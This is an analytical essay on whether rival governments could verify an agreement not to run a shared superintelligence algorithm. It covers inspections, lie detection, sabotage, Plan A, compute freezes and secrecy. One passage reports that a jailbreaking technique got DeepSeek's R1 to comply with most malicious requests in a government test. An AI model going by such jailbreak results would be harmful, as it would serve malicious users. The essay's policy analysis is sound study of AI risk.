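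The polygraph, or lie detector, measures bodily reactions such as pulse and sweating. In 2003 the American National Academy of Sciences concluded that it detects liars at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", according to MIT Technology Review. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, judged in 2008 that technology for reading intentions from a distance was far off, and that cultural differences might prove insurmountable without years of training, according to Aftergood (2021). That judgement is old and concerns hidden fighters, not officials in an interview room. Baker and colleagues (2025) point out that interviews can also expose lies without any device, through inconsistencies in what people say. They write that lie detection more reliable than what existed in 2025 would be one way to make interviews relatively robust, but they do not recommend developing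 it, because governments could abuse it.

A moderately good lie-detection test would not reveal a secret run if inspectors gave it to everyone. Suppose that 10,000 Chinese officials take a test that catches 90 per cent of liars and wrongly fails 10 per cent of honest people. If 20 of them are hiding a secret run, about 1,016 will fail. If there is no secret run, about 1,000 will fail, and chance could easily move that number by 30 in either direction.

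The same test would be far more useful on the ten officials who would have to approve a run. If they were hiding one, about nine would fail, compared with about one if they were not. But they would have to agree to take the test, and a leader could hide the run from most of them or choose people who had trained to pass. Both governments would also have to trust the examiner. An American allowed to question China's top leaders about AI could learn a good deal about their other plans from how they answer.

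### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman believe that this last difficulty explains why arms control is so rare. They argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain it, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can open its territory to inspectors. Such a state often refuses because inspectors who can confirm that it isn't arming can also learn how to attack it.

In their model, one state can arm, while the other watches and may respond. In each round, the first state can pay to arm, with a chance *λ* of succeeding in that round. If it fails, the other discovers the attempt with probability *τ*. Opening up to inspectors raises *τ*, but what they see also improves the watching state's prospects in a war. An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions:

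- *Transparency.* *τ* must be high enough that secret arming does not pay.
- *Security.* *τ* must be low enough that the watching state would rather keep the agreement than attack with what its inspectors have learned.

If the minimum level of inspection is above the maximum, no level will work. If inspectors learn nothing of military use, only the minimum matters, and Coe and Vaynman show that the two states can then always reach a deal, even if the first state could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. This is because a state that sees everything is no worse off militarily with the deal than without it.

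That last result is less reassuring for a shared algorithm, because each government has left its own copy switched off and would be less prepared for a rival's run than if it had never signed. Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both states can arm, but they assume that little arming happens in one round, so a state can react before its rival finishes. The chance of discovering an attempt before it succeeds is *τ*(1 − *λ*). If *τ* is 90 per cent, the chance is 81 per cent when *λ* is 10 per cent, but only 9 per cent when *λ* is 90 per cent.

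Iraq illustrates the trade-off between proving compliance and protecting security. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, yet he kept obstructing inspections of his palaces and of the Special Security Office, which had concealed the programmes but also protected his life. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq had no hidden weapons, but American officials took Saddam's obstruction as a sign that it did, and the United States invaded in 2003.

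States have reached agreements that avoid the trade-off. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could see under construction, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few stocks its forces had. In the 1970s, satellites let states count missile silos without sending inspectors. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries, so the problem extends beyond unusual cases.

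AI laboratories have most of the features that make the trade-off severe. Military and civilian users may share chips, and a data centre holds customers' data and the weights of models that the agreement doesn't require anyone to share. Inspectors would also learn where a country's AI is most vulnerable. Relatively cheap attacks could disable today's top AI data centres for months, according to a study described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Sharing the algorithm would remove only one of the secrets that inspectors might steal.

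Searching for a hidden cluster is even worse, because the most likely hiding places are military bases and intelligence facilities, where inspectors would find the most other secrets. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, China would lose more than the United States from such searches, because more about America is already public. Their theory doesn't rule out a deal. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

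### Inspections that reveal only compliance

Engineers can sometimes reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy. For the INF Treaty, American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. The final treaty let inspectors into far fewer places. At one missile factory, a sensor checked whether each departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

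For AI, the equivalent would be a computer that both governments have examined and neither controls. It would receive secret records from a data centre, check them against the agreed rules and release only the result. An AI system inside it could read far more than human inspectors, and both sides could erase its memory afterwards. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a similar scheme, with a jointly verified data centre and special monitoring hardware in the data centres under inspection.

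They judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort, or by 2030 if the effort had started when the report appeared. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and include rapid progress in algorithms, training spread over many small sites, and military use of the same systems. Even after those five years, rules for mobile weapons that contain AI would remain very hard to verify.

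This is a strong answer for declared data centres. An AI inspector could also help search for undeclared ones, for instance by reading a ministry's budgets, electricity bills and personnel files without showing them to the other government. But it would see only the records it received, and a state that had kept a data centre off its books could hand over consistent files that left it out. Somebody would still have to check the files against outside evidence.

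### After detection

In "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of discovery does not by itself deter a government from cheating. To be deterred, the government must also expect to lose more from the victim's response than it gains by cheating. Even a perfect detector is therefore useless if the victim has no good response or will not use the one it has.

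The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, deep inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty allowed. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of a probable violation in January 1984, and the two governments argued for years while construction went on. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did not admit that the radar broke the treaty until October 1989. The radar was the size of a stadium and could not be moved, yet it took six years to settle what it was for. A secret AI run would probably be harder to prove, because a rack of chips looks the same whether it runs weather forecasts or a superintelligence.

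Iran shows that the response can be slow even when the facts are fairly clear. An exile group exposed its enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed another plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which their intelligence services had watched for years. Iran said all its enrichment was for peaceful purposes. The 2015 nuclear agreement tried to make punishment nearly automatic. If one party complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. The United States left the agreement in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Iran began openly exceeding the limits in 2019, but Britain, France and Germany did not trigger the return of sanctions until August 2025.

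Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that for a century Washington has followed treaties to the letter while its adversaries have ignored them when they became inconvenient. Keith Payne adds in the foreword that American officials avoid acting on violations to protect the negotiations. Krasnoyarsk partly supports this, since the United States stayed in the treaty throughout. But the radar never went into operation and Moscow eventually demolished it, so waiting did the United States little harm. Waiting six years for a rival to shut down a secret superintelligence would probably be fatal.

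Evidence from a spy causes a further delay. To convince allies or its own public, a government may have to reveal how it got the evidence, and it can lose the source by doing so. If it keeps the evidence secret, nobody else has grounds to act.

### Four responses to a secret run

Suppose that Washington does become convinced that Beijing is running the algorithm somewhere. It could respond in four main ways:

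| Response | If the location is unknown | If the system is already running |
|---|---|---|
| Resume development | Possible | Useful only if the second system is ready in time |
| Sanctions | Possible | Too slow |
| Sabotage | Strikes are impossible; a cyberattack might get through | Has to stop every copy |
| Reversible progress | Removes declared chips, not the hidden ones | Leaves the hidden system intact |

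Washington could resume development without knowing anything about the site, which is a great advantage. But that would mean starting a second dangerous system, and the first might act before the second was ready.

Sanctions can also be imposed without knowing where the secret run is taking place, but they work by making a country poorer over months or years. A government that expects a superintelligence to give it control over the world's economy has little reason to fear them. They might work better against preparations for a run, for example if spies discovered an undeclared building before it held any chips.

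*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, centres on sabotage. They describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any state that tries to gain sole control through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would start with espionage and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If these failed, the rivals could threaten or carry out attacks on power plants and data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state cannot expect to finish such a project undisturbed, because big data centres are easy to find and hard to protect.

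That reasoning is plausible for the giant sites it covers, and the study in TIME supports it, since the study's warnings concern such sites. It applies less well to a hidden cluster, because bombers need to know where their target is. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's known nuclear plants, and afterwards international inspectors could not say where about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium had gone.

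Malicious software can sometimes reach sites that aircraft cannot. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, spread between computers until it reached the centrifuges at Natanz, which had no internet connection. A similar worm could reach a site whose location its makers did not know, if the site used infected equipment or software. But Stuxnet's makers knew in detail which machines they wanted to break, and the attack took years to prepare.

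Sabotage becomes much harder once a system has finished training. The weights may fit on a portable drive, so destroying one site achieves little if another has a copy. The system might also be better at computer security than anyone working against it. If Washington could not find the hidden site, it might threaten Beijing's declared data centres instead. Carrying out that threat would punish Beijing without stopping the secret run, and the threat would deter only a government that valued those data centres more than what it might gain from the run.

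Plan A would prepare this kind of punishment in advance. It calls for progress to be reversible, so that if the deal breaks down, both sides lose the computing power they have added since it began. Each rival could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips. Each side could also build new data centres in third countries within its rival's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. A government that broke the deal would then lose most of its legal chips at once, a far quicker penalty than sanctions.

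If each government could switch off the other's new data centres, that might well deter either from openly leaving the agreement. It would work badly against a secret run, because the hidden chips have no switch. If both sides lost their new data centres, the hidden chips would make up a larger share of what remained. If Washington had 200 times as many chips as the hidden site and Beijing disabled 95 per cent of them at the moment of its breakout, Washington would have only 10 times as many. The cheating government could use the switches for an attack it would otherwise have to prepare. Requiring a third party's consent to use a switch could reduce this danger, but it would also slow down an honest response.

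### Promising not to exploit the advantage

If no response works in time, the side without a superintelligence depends on how the other side chooses to use its own. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether a state could convince its rivals beforehand that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to. They write about an American lead that everyone can see coming, and they aim to keep a frightened rival from attacking.

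The model is a game with three steps. First, Washington learns whether it is restrained or aggressive, which Beijing cannot observe, and sends a costly signal of size *m*. Beijing then either attacks, which lowers each side's payoff by *c*, or waits. If Beijing waits, Washington gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth *V_D* to an aggressive Washington and nothing to a restrained one, and it lowers Beijing's payoff by *V_B*, which is more than *c*.

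A signal usually cannot show which type Washington is. An aggressive government has even more to gain from preventing an attack, so it will pay for any signal that a restrained one would pay for. The signal has to change what an aggressive government would later want to do:

| Kind of cost | Example | Can it restrain an aggressive government? |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands: due only if the promise is broken | Public pledges and the loss of reputation | Yes, if *m* is at least *V_D* |
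| Sunk: due now in any case | Money spent on a gesture | No |
| Instalment: due later in any case | Upkeep of a joint institution | No |
| Reducible: returned if the promise is kept | Assets held by a third party | Yes, if *m* is at least *V_D* |

The difficulty is the size of *V_D*. Lost reputation may matter little to a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation, and a large sum of money today may be trivial to an economy run by powerful AI. Patell and Guest consider chips a promising asset for a third party to hold. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy them if the United States broke the agreement.

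A restrained government may also become aggressive before the last step. If the probability of this is *p*, Beijing waits only if *p* is no more than *c*/*V_B*. If a preventive war would be a tenth as bad for Beijing as being crushed, Beijing can accept at most a 10 per cent chance of such a change. Patell and Guest therefore suggest additional safeguards, such as stronger powers for Congress over first strikes, AI systems trained to respect other countries' sovereignty, and, more speculatively, weapons that can fire only after an attack.

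They conclude that a credible promise would be very hard to make if the rival were certain that Washington would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, but much more feasible if the rival had realistic doubts. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that Washington would get it, and a 20 per cent chance that Washington would exploit it. The combined risk is 5 per cent, and Beijing waits. If Beijing were sure that the advantage was possible and that Washington would get it, the risk would be 20 per cent, and Beijing would attack.

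Sharing a working algorithm removes much of the doubt on which this conclusion depends. A secret run also skips the second step of the game, because a rival that doesn't know about the run can't decide whether to attack. And a government that has broken its promise not to run the algorithm will find it hard to convince anyone that it will keep its promise about how to use it. The safeguards would have to be in place before the run, and to trust them, each side would have to believe that the other has no secret AI system. Patell and Guest list the absence of such systems among the things that are extremely difficult to verify.

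Even so, a promise to leave the loser some control could matter a great deal if both sides believed it, because much of the pressure to run the algorithm comes from fear of what the winner would do. With Gan's payoffs, a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe and no control for the loser, a government refrains only if it is at least 67 per cent confident that its rival is refraining too. If both governments believed that any winner would leave the loser an eighth of the control, the necessary confidence would fall to 33 per cent. If they expected the winner to leave a quarter, a government would refrain however little it trusted its rival to do the same.

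## Proposals that avoid or accept the problem

Most published plans for controlling superintelligence try to prevent the situation in which two governments hold the same efficient algorithm and each can run it unseen. They differ in what a hidden stock of chips would be worth if that happened anyway:

| Proposal | What the two sides share | What they limit | What a hidden stock buys once the algorithm exists |
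|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | All research | New methods and the ability of models | A head start against a huge declared fleet |
| Frozen compute | Depends on the version | Chips | A head start against a much smaller fleet |
| Dismantled chip industry | Little | Chips, factories and machines | Perhaps the world's only superintelligence for years |
| Secrecy | Research, but only between the two governments | Publication and access | The same head start, for two governments instead of thousands of groups |
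| Keeping a lead | Nothing | China's access to chips and American models | Surprise only, since no agreement forbids an open run |

### Growing compute and slowing algorithms

Plan A relies mainly on adding chips, because covert teams could copy better algorithms. It would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge libraries of training exercises, software designed for particular chips, and methods that help only in very large runs. A covert project would then fall further behind every year.

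This works only if regulators recognise a dangerous method in time, and an efficient algorithm could look harmless at first. One participant in the online discussion imagined an Indian company that publishes a paper on training data meant to make its AI more pleasant to use. A lenient regulator has approved the work. Some academics feel the model has become smarter, although the standard tests don't show it. They write to an American agency that is also handling complaints about bias in a European model and about an ocean data centre that harms fish.

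In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that the growing fleet is itself a danger. Compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Whoever broke the deal could also use all the banned methods immediately, because companies have to publish them.

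The shortest of these times is doubtful. One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week, take the same time however many chips a project has. But the case against Plan A doesn't depend on a one-day explosion, because even two months would be far shorter than the window of almost seven months that Gan's model requires.

Whether the extra compute makes the world less safe depends on what would have happened without Plan A. Davidson writes that if the ordinary race were 99 per cent likely to end in extinction, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if the risk were only 10 per cent, because a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, Plan A could create a new danger.

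If the algorithm is shared, Plan A's growth in chips also makes a secret training run less attractive and a sudden open one more attractive. A hundredfold increase on the scenario's 200 million chips means at least 20 billion. Suppose that training takes 500,000 hidden chips six months. A country with a third of the 20 billion could in principle do the same work in about 20 minutes, though no real training run can be split so neatly across chips. Its government would therefore gain little from hidden chips and would do better to throw out the inspectors and use the declared ones. A rival that noticed a slow secret run could also respond almost at once.

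Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes Plan A's answer as "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each side can destroy the other's new data centres. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out such a strike. He points out that nuclear deterrence keeps the peace because each side is afraid to strike, whereas this arrangement needs the side that was cheated to strike and accept retaliation.

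Both sides would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could soon replace the lost data centres, and by then these would make up most of their economies. China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. In the scenario, it has about half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much in the older chips that both keep in storage, out of each other's reach. If the United States cheated, China might well prefer racing to destroying the data centres. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for a human order. That would make the threat more credible, but a single false alarm could then ruin both countries.

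The people who proposed Plan A do not claim that it is safe. They see a 5 to 20 per cent chance of something like it happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with them. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does happen.

### Limiting compute

Forethought proposes doing the opposite at first, by banning new chips and factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software. If this went badly, governments could still add compute later, which would be much easier than demolishing data centres they had already paid for. The drawback is that better software leaks to covert projects. Davidson would reduce the leaks by tightening security and designing the best software to run badly on any hardware but its own.

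In the discussion of Plan A, one participant proposed a similar version called "Plan A*" and thought it might gain 15 to 30 years. One of Plan A's authors concedes that limits on compute would be easier to enforce than limits on algorithms. But the participant who proposed Plan A* expects algorithms to keep improving, though more slowly, so the efficient algorithm would eventually arrive and the hidden chips would still exist.

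MIRI's draft treaty tries to limit both. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with these rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model.
- Developers need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and may use only approved methods.
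- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. In 2025 that many cost about 500,000 dollars.
- Members ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

Running continuously, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in one and a half to two years, so a small group that stays within the chip limit can't quickly exceed the training limit. A government with 10,000 hidden chips could reach 10²⁴ in a day.

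The research ban is the most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it themselves. They consider it necessary because better algorithms would weaken any limit on chips. If computing requirements kept falling threefold a year, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop below one chip within three years to give the same protection, and governments would end up monitoring home computers. A sudden advance would be worse because it would come without warning. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would watch these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and an unapproved method in a monitored run would be evidence of forbidden research.

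The main strength of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is that it tries to stop anyone from finding the algorithm, but it offers little if somebody finds it anyway. They acknowledge that the agreement would not withstand a new approach that needed far less compute. They also expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

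The most drastic version is a form of "Plan S", the discussion's term for a long shutdown of AI development. Its supporters would destroy a large share of the existing chips, the factories and the lithography machines, and disperse the teams that know how to build them. Scher and colleagues, who would leave existing chips in place, estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene.

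One Plan A author thought this might be at least as good as Plan A, but conceded that 100,000 hidden chips might be worth far more in such a world. The author imagined a 2040 in which negotiations over a safe restart are making no progress, while the covert team has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research. The author did not find it obvious which of the two worlds would be safer.

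Rough numbers support the concession. A covert project's 100,000 chips would equal 0.05% of the declared fleet in Plan A's 2029 scenario, and 0.5% of the 20 million chips that Epoch has counted. If governments froze compute at today's level and the victim had half of it, its 10 million chips could match six months of the covert project's work in about two days, provided the work could be divided neatly among them. If governments had dismantled the chip industry, the victim would first have to rebuild it. That decade-long delay, meant to guard against new violators, would then protect a violator that had hidden its chips beforehand.

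### Restricting the knowledge

The commenter whose proposal started the exchange about secret runs also wants to end AI research by dissolving the laboratories and making it illegal to fund or train researchers. While that isn't possible, the commenter wants security clearances and criminal penalties for passing on advanced knowledge. Researchers build on each other's results, and Google's publication of the transformer made the success of OpenAI and Anthropic possible. If the law had kept such discoveries inside one laboratory, the field would have moved more slowly.

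Keeping the algorithm secret would also greatly reduce the number of possible violators. If 10,000 groups had it and each had a one in a thousand chance of running it, somebody almost certainly would. With only two governments, restraint is at least possible. Secrecy is also easier to reverse than openness, since nobody can withdraw an idea once it is public. One participant therefore favoured plans that can be amended later.

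Limits on what researchers may say would mainly harm public debate. One of Plan A's authors replied that they would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and developers' safety claims, but was open to stricter limits if the political will appeared. The commenter answered that anyone still unconvinced of the danger had already ignored the available evidence, so more publications would change few minds. That may be true of the public, but the argument is weak when applied to governments. Washington will refrain only if it believes that Beijing also takes the danger seriously, and statements by independent Chinese scientists who can speak freely are some of the best evidence of that. If every expert held a clearance, each government might suspect that the other was staging its scientists' warnings.

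Nuclear secrecy is the natural precedent. Since 1946 American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists. Secrecy did not keep the design from the main rival, the Soviet Union, which got it from Klaus Fuchs and other spies and tested its first bomb in 1949. Capable outsiders could also work out a design themselves. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without access to secrets to design a bomb from public sources, and within about three years they had a design that experts judged workable.

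Few countries have nuclear weapons today, largely because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are so hard to make. Secrecy also slowed their spread. The large numbers of chips that today's AI needs form a similar physical barrier. An efficient algorithm would remove most of that barrier, leaving little besides secrecy to stop the algorithm from spreading. Even if the two governments kept it from everyone else, each could still run it in secret, because both would already know the method.

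### Buying time

If neither chip controls nor secrecy can prevent secret runs forever, governments can still try to be better prepared when one happens. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog described Plan A as this kind of preparation, in which the United States gives up part of its lead so that the world has several years for alignment research, knowing that China will cheat in small ways and eventually leave the agreement.

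What the delay is worth depends on how fast the research reduces the danger. Suppose that somebody runs the algorithm after *w* years on average, with the same chance in every year, and that research halves the risk of catastrophe every *k* years. If the risk starts at *p*₀, the expected risk when the run comes is *p*₀/(1 + 0.69*w*/*k*). The following figures assume a starting risk of 50 per cent:

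| Average delay | Risk halves every 2 years | Every 5 years | Every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 30% | 39% | 47% |
| 5 years | 18% | 30% | 43% |
| 10 years | 11% | 21% | 37% |
| 20 years | 6% | 13% | 30% |

The experts disagree mostly about how much time alignment research needs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects that even one or two additional years of it could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of the time was like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria, but that today's models offer plenty to learn from. Scher and colleagues think that five years might help substantially but might also be too few, and they want to be ready for decades. They doubt that AI systems could safely do most of the alignment research, since a system able to solve the hardest problems may itself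 be dangerous.

Even the left-hand column may be too optimistic for an efficient algorithm. If the algorithm works very differently from today's language models, methods developed for them may not carry over, and useful research can start only once someone finds the algorithm. The formula also assumes that research progress doesn't bring the run forward, but a government that holds back out of fear may go ahead once the research starts to succeed.

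Scher and colleagues would lift their ban once the field had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that its methods work on a superintelligence. They also want strong controls against misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. These are sensible conditions for an agreed restart, but they would not delay a secret run. A government that expects a secret run should start with measures that would help even if the run came early. It could give its rival every alignment method it has, since the more careless government may run the algorithm first. It could also protect its data centres and weapons against the cyberattack that a small covert project would most likely need.

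The argument for buying time fails if nobody finds a solution in that time. The commenter who favoured secrecy hoped only that the delay would let somebody come up with "some miracle".

### Keeping a lead

Others would rather not make such a deal. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that democracies must stay ahead because the Chinese Communist Party could use powerful AI for repression and military advantage. It calls for tighter export controls on chips and for measures against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. It estimates that with both, American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. Feith (2026) similarly told the Senate in June that export controls preserve America's advantages in a race it has to win.

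The best argument for a lead is that it lets the leader be more careful. Companies in a close race skip safety tests that a company two years ahead has time to run. Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions, though it competes with them and would benefit from the controls it recommends. However, in a test by an American government agency, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

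Another sceptical reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued, reasonably, that Beijing could gain from signing Plan A and cheating even if its covert project failed, because the agreement would still slow America down.

The plan depends on chips remaining decisive. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, and it says better algorithms multiply compute but don't replace it. That describes current methods well, but if an algorithm needed only 10,000 chips, China would already have far more than enough, and export controls could not take them away. America could run more copies, but it could not stop China from running the algorithm. Its lead would last only until Chinese researchers stole the method or found it themselves, and without an agreement Beijing wouldn't have to hide the run.

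A lead also puts pressure on the country that is behind. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) cites a warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American projects if it believed American companies were close to a decisive system. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in fearing that AI will escape human control while expecting it to serve whichever country builds it first. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one.

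Anthropic's position has changed since May, but less than its recent statements suggest. According to Fudan University, the company proposed in 2026 that leading laboratories coordinate to slow down or pause the training of frontier models, under strict conditions. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a July statement by employees of AI companies asking Washington to support an international effort to pace AI development. In September he wrote that companies must slow down, and proposed coordination with China as one of three steps. But in a passage that Bauschard discusses, he held that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows.

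In November, Amodei (2026) confirmed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. On 7 December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Anthropic now wants a slower pace, but it still wants the lead and would not share chips or algorithms.

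AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues for beginning with American regulation partly because it could also slow China, whose companies would have less capable American models to draw on. That argument, too, applies only while the best methods come from America. Once both governments have an efficient algorithm, Amodei's condition for a pause becomes very hard to meet, because each could verify only that the other had frozen its declared chips.
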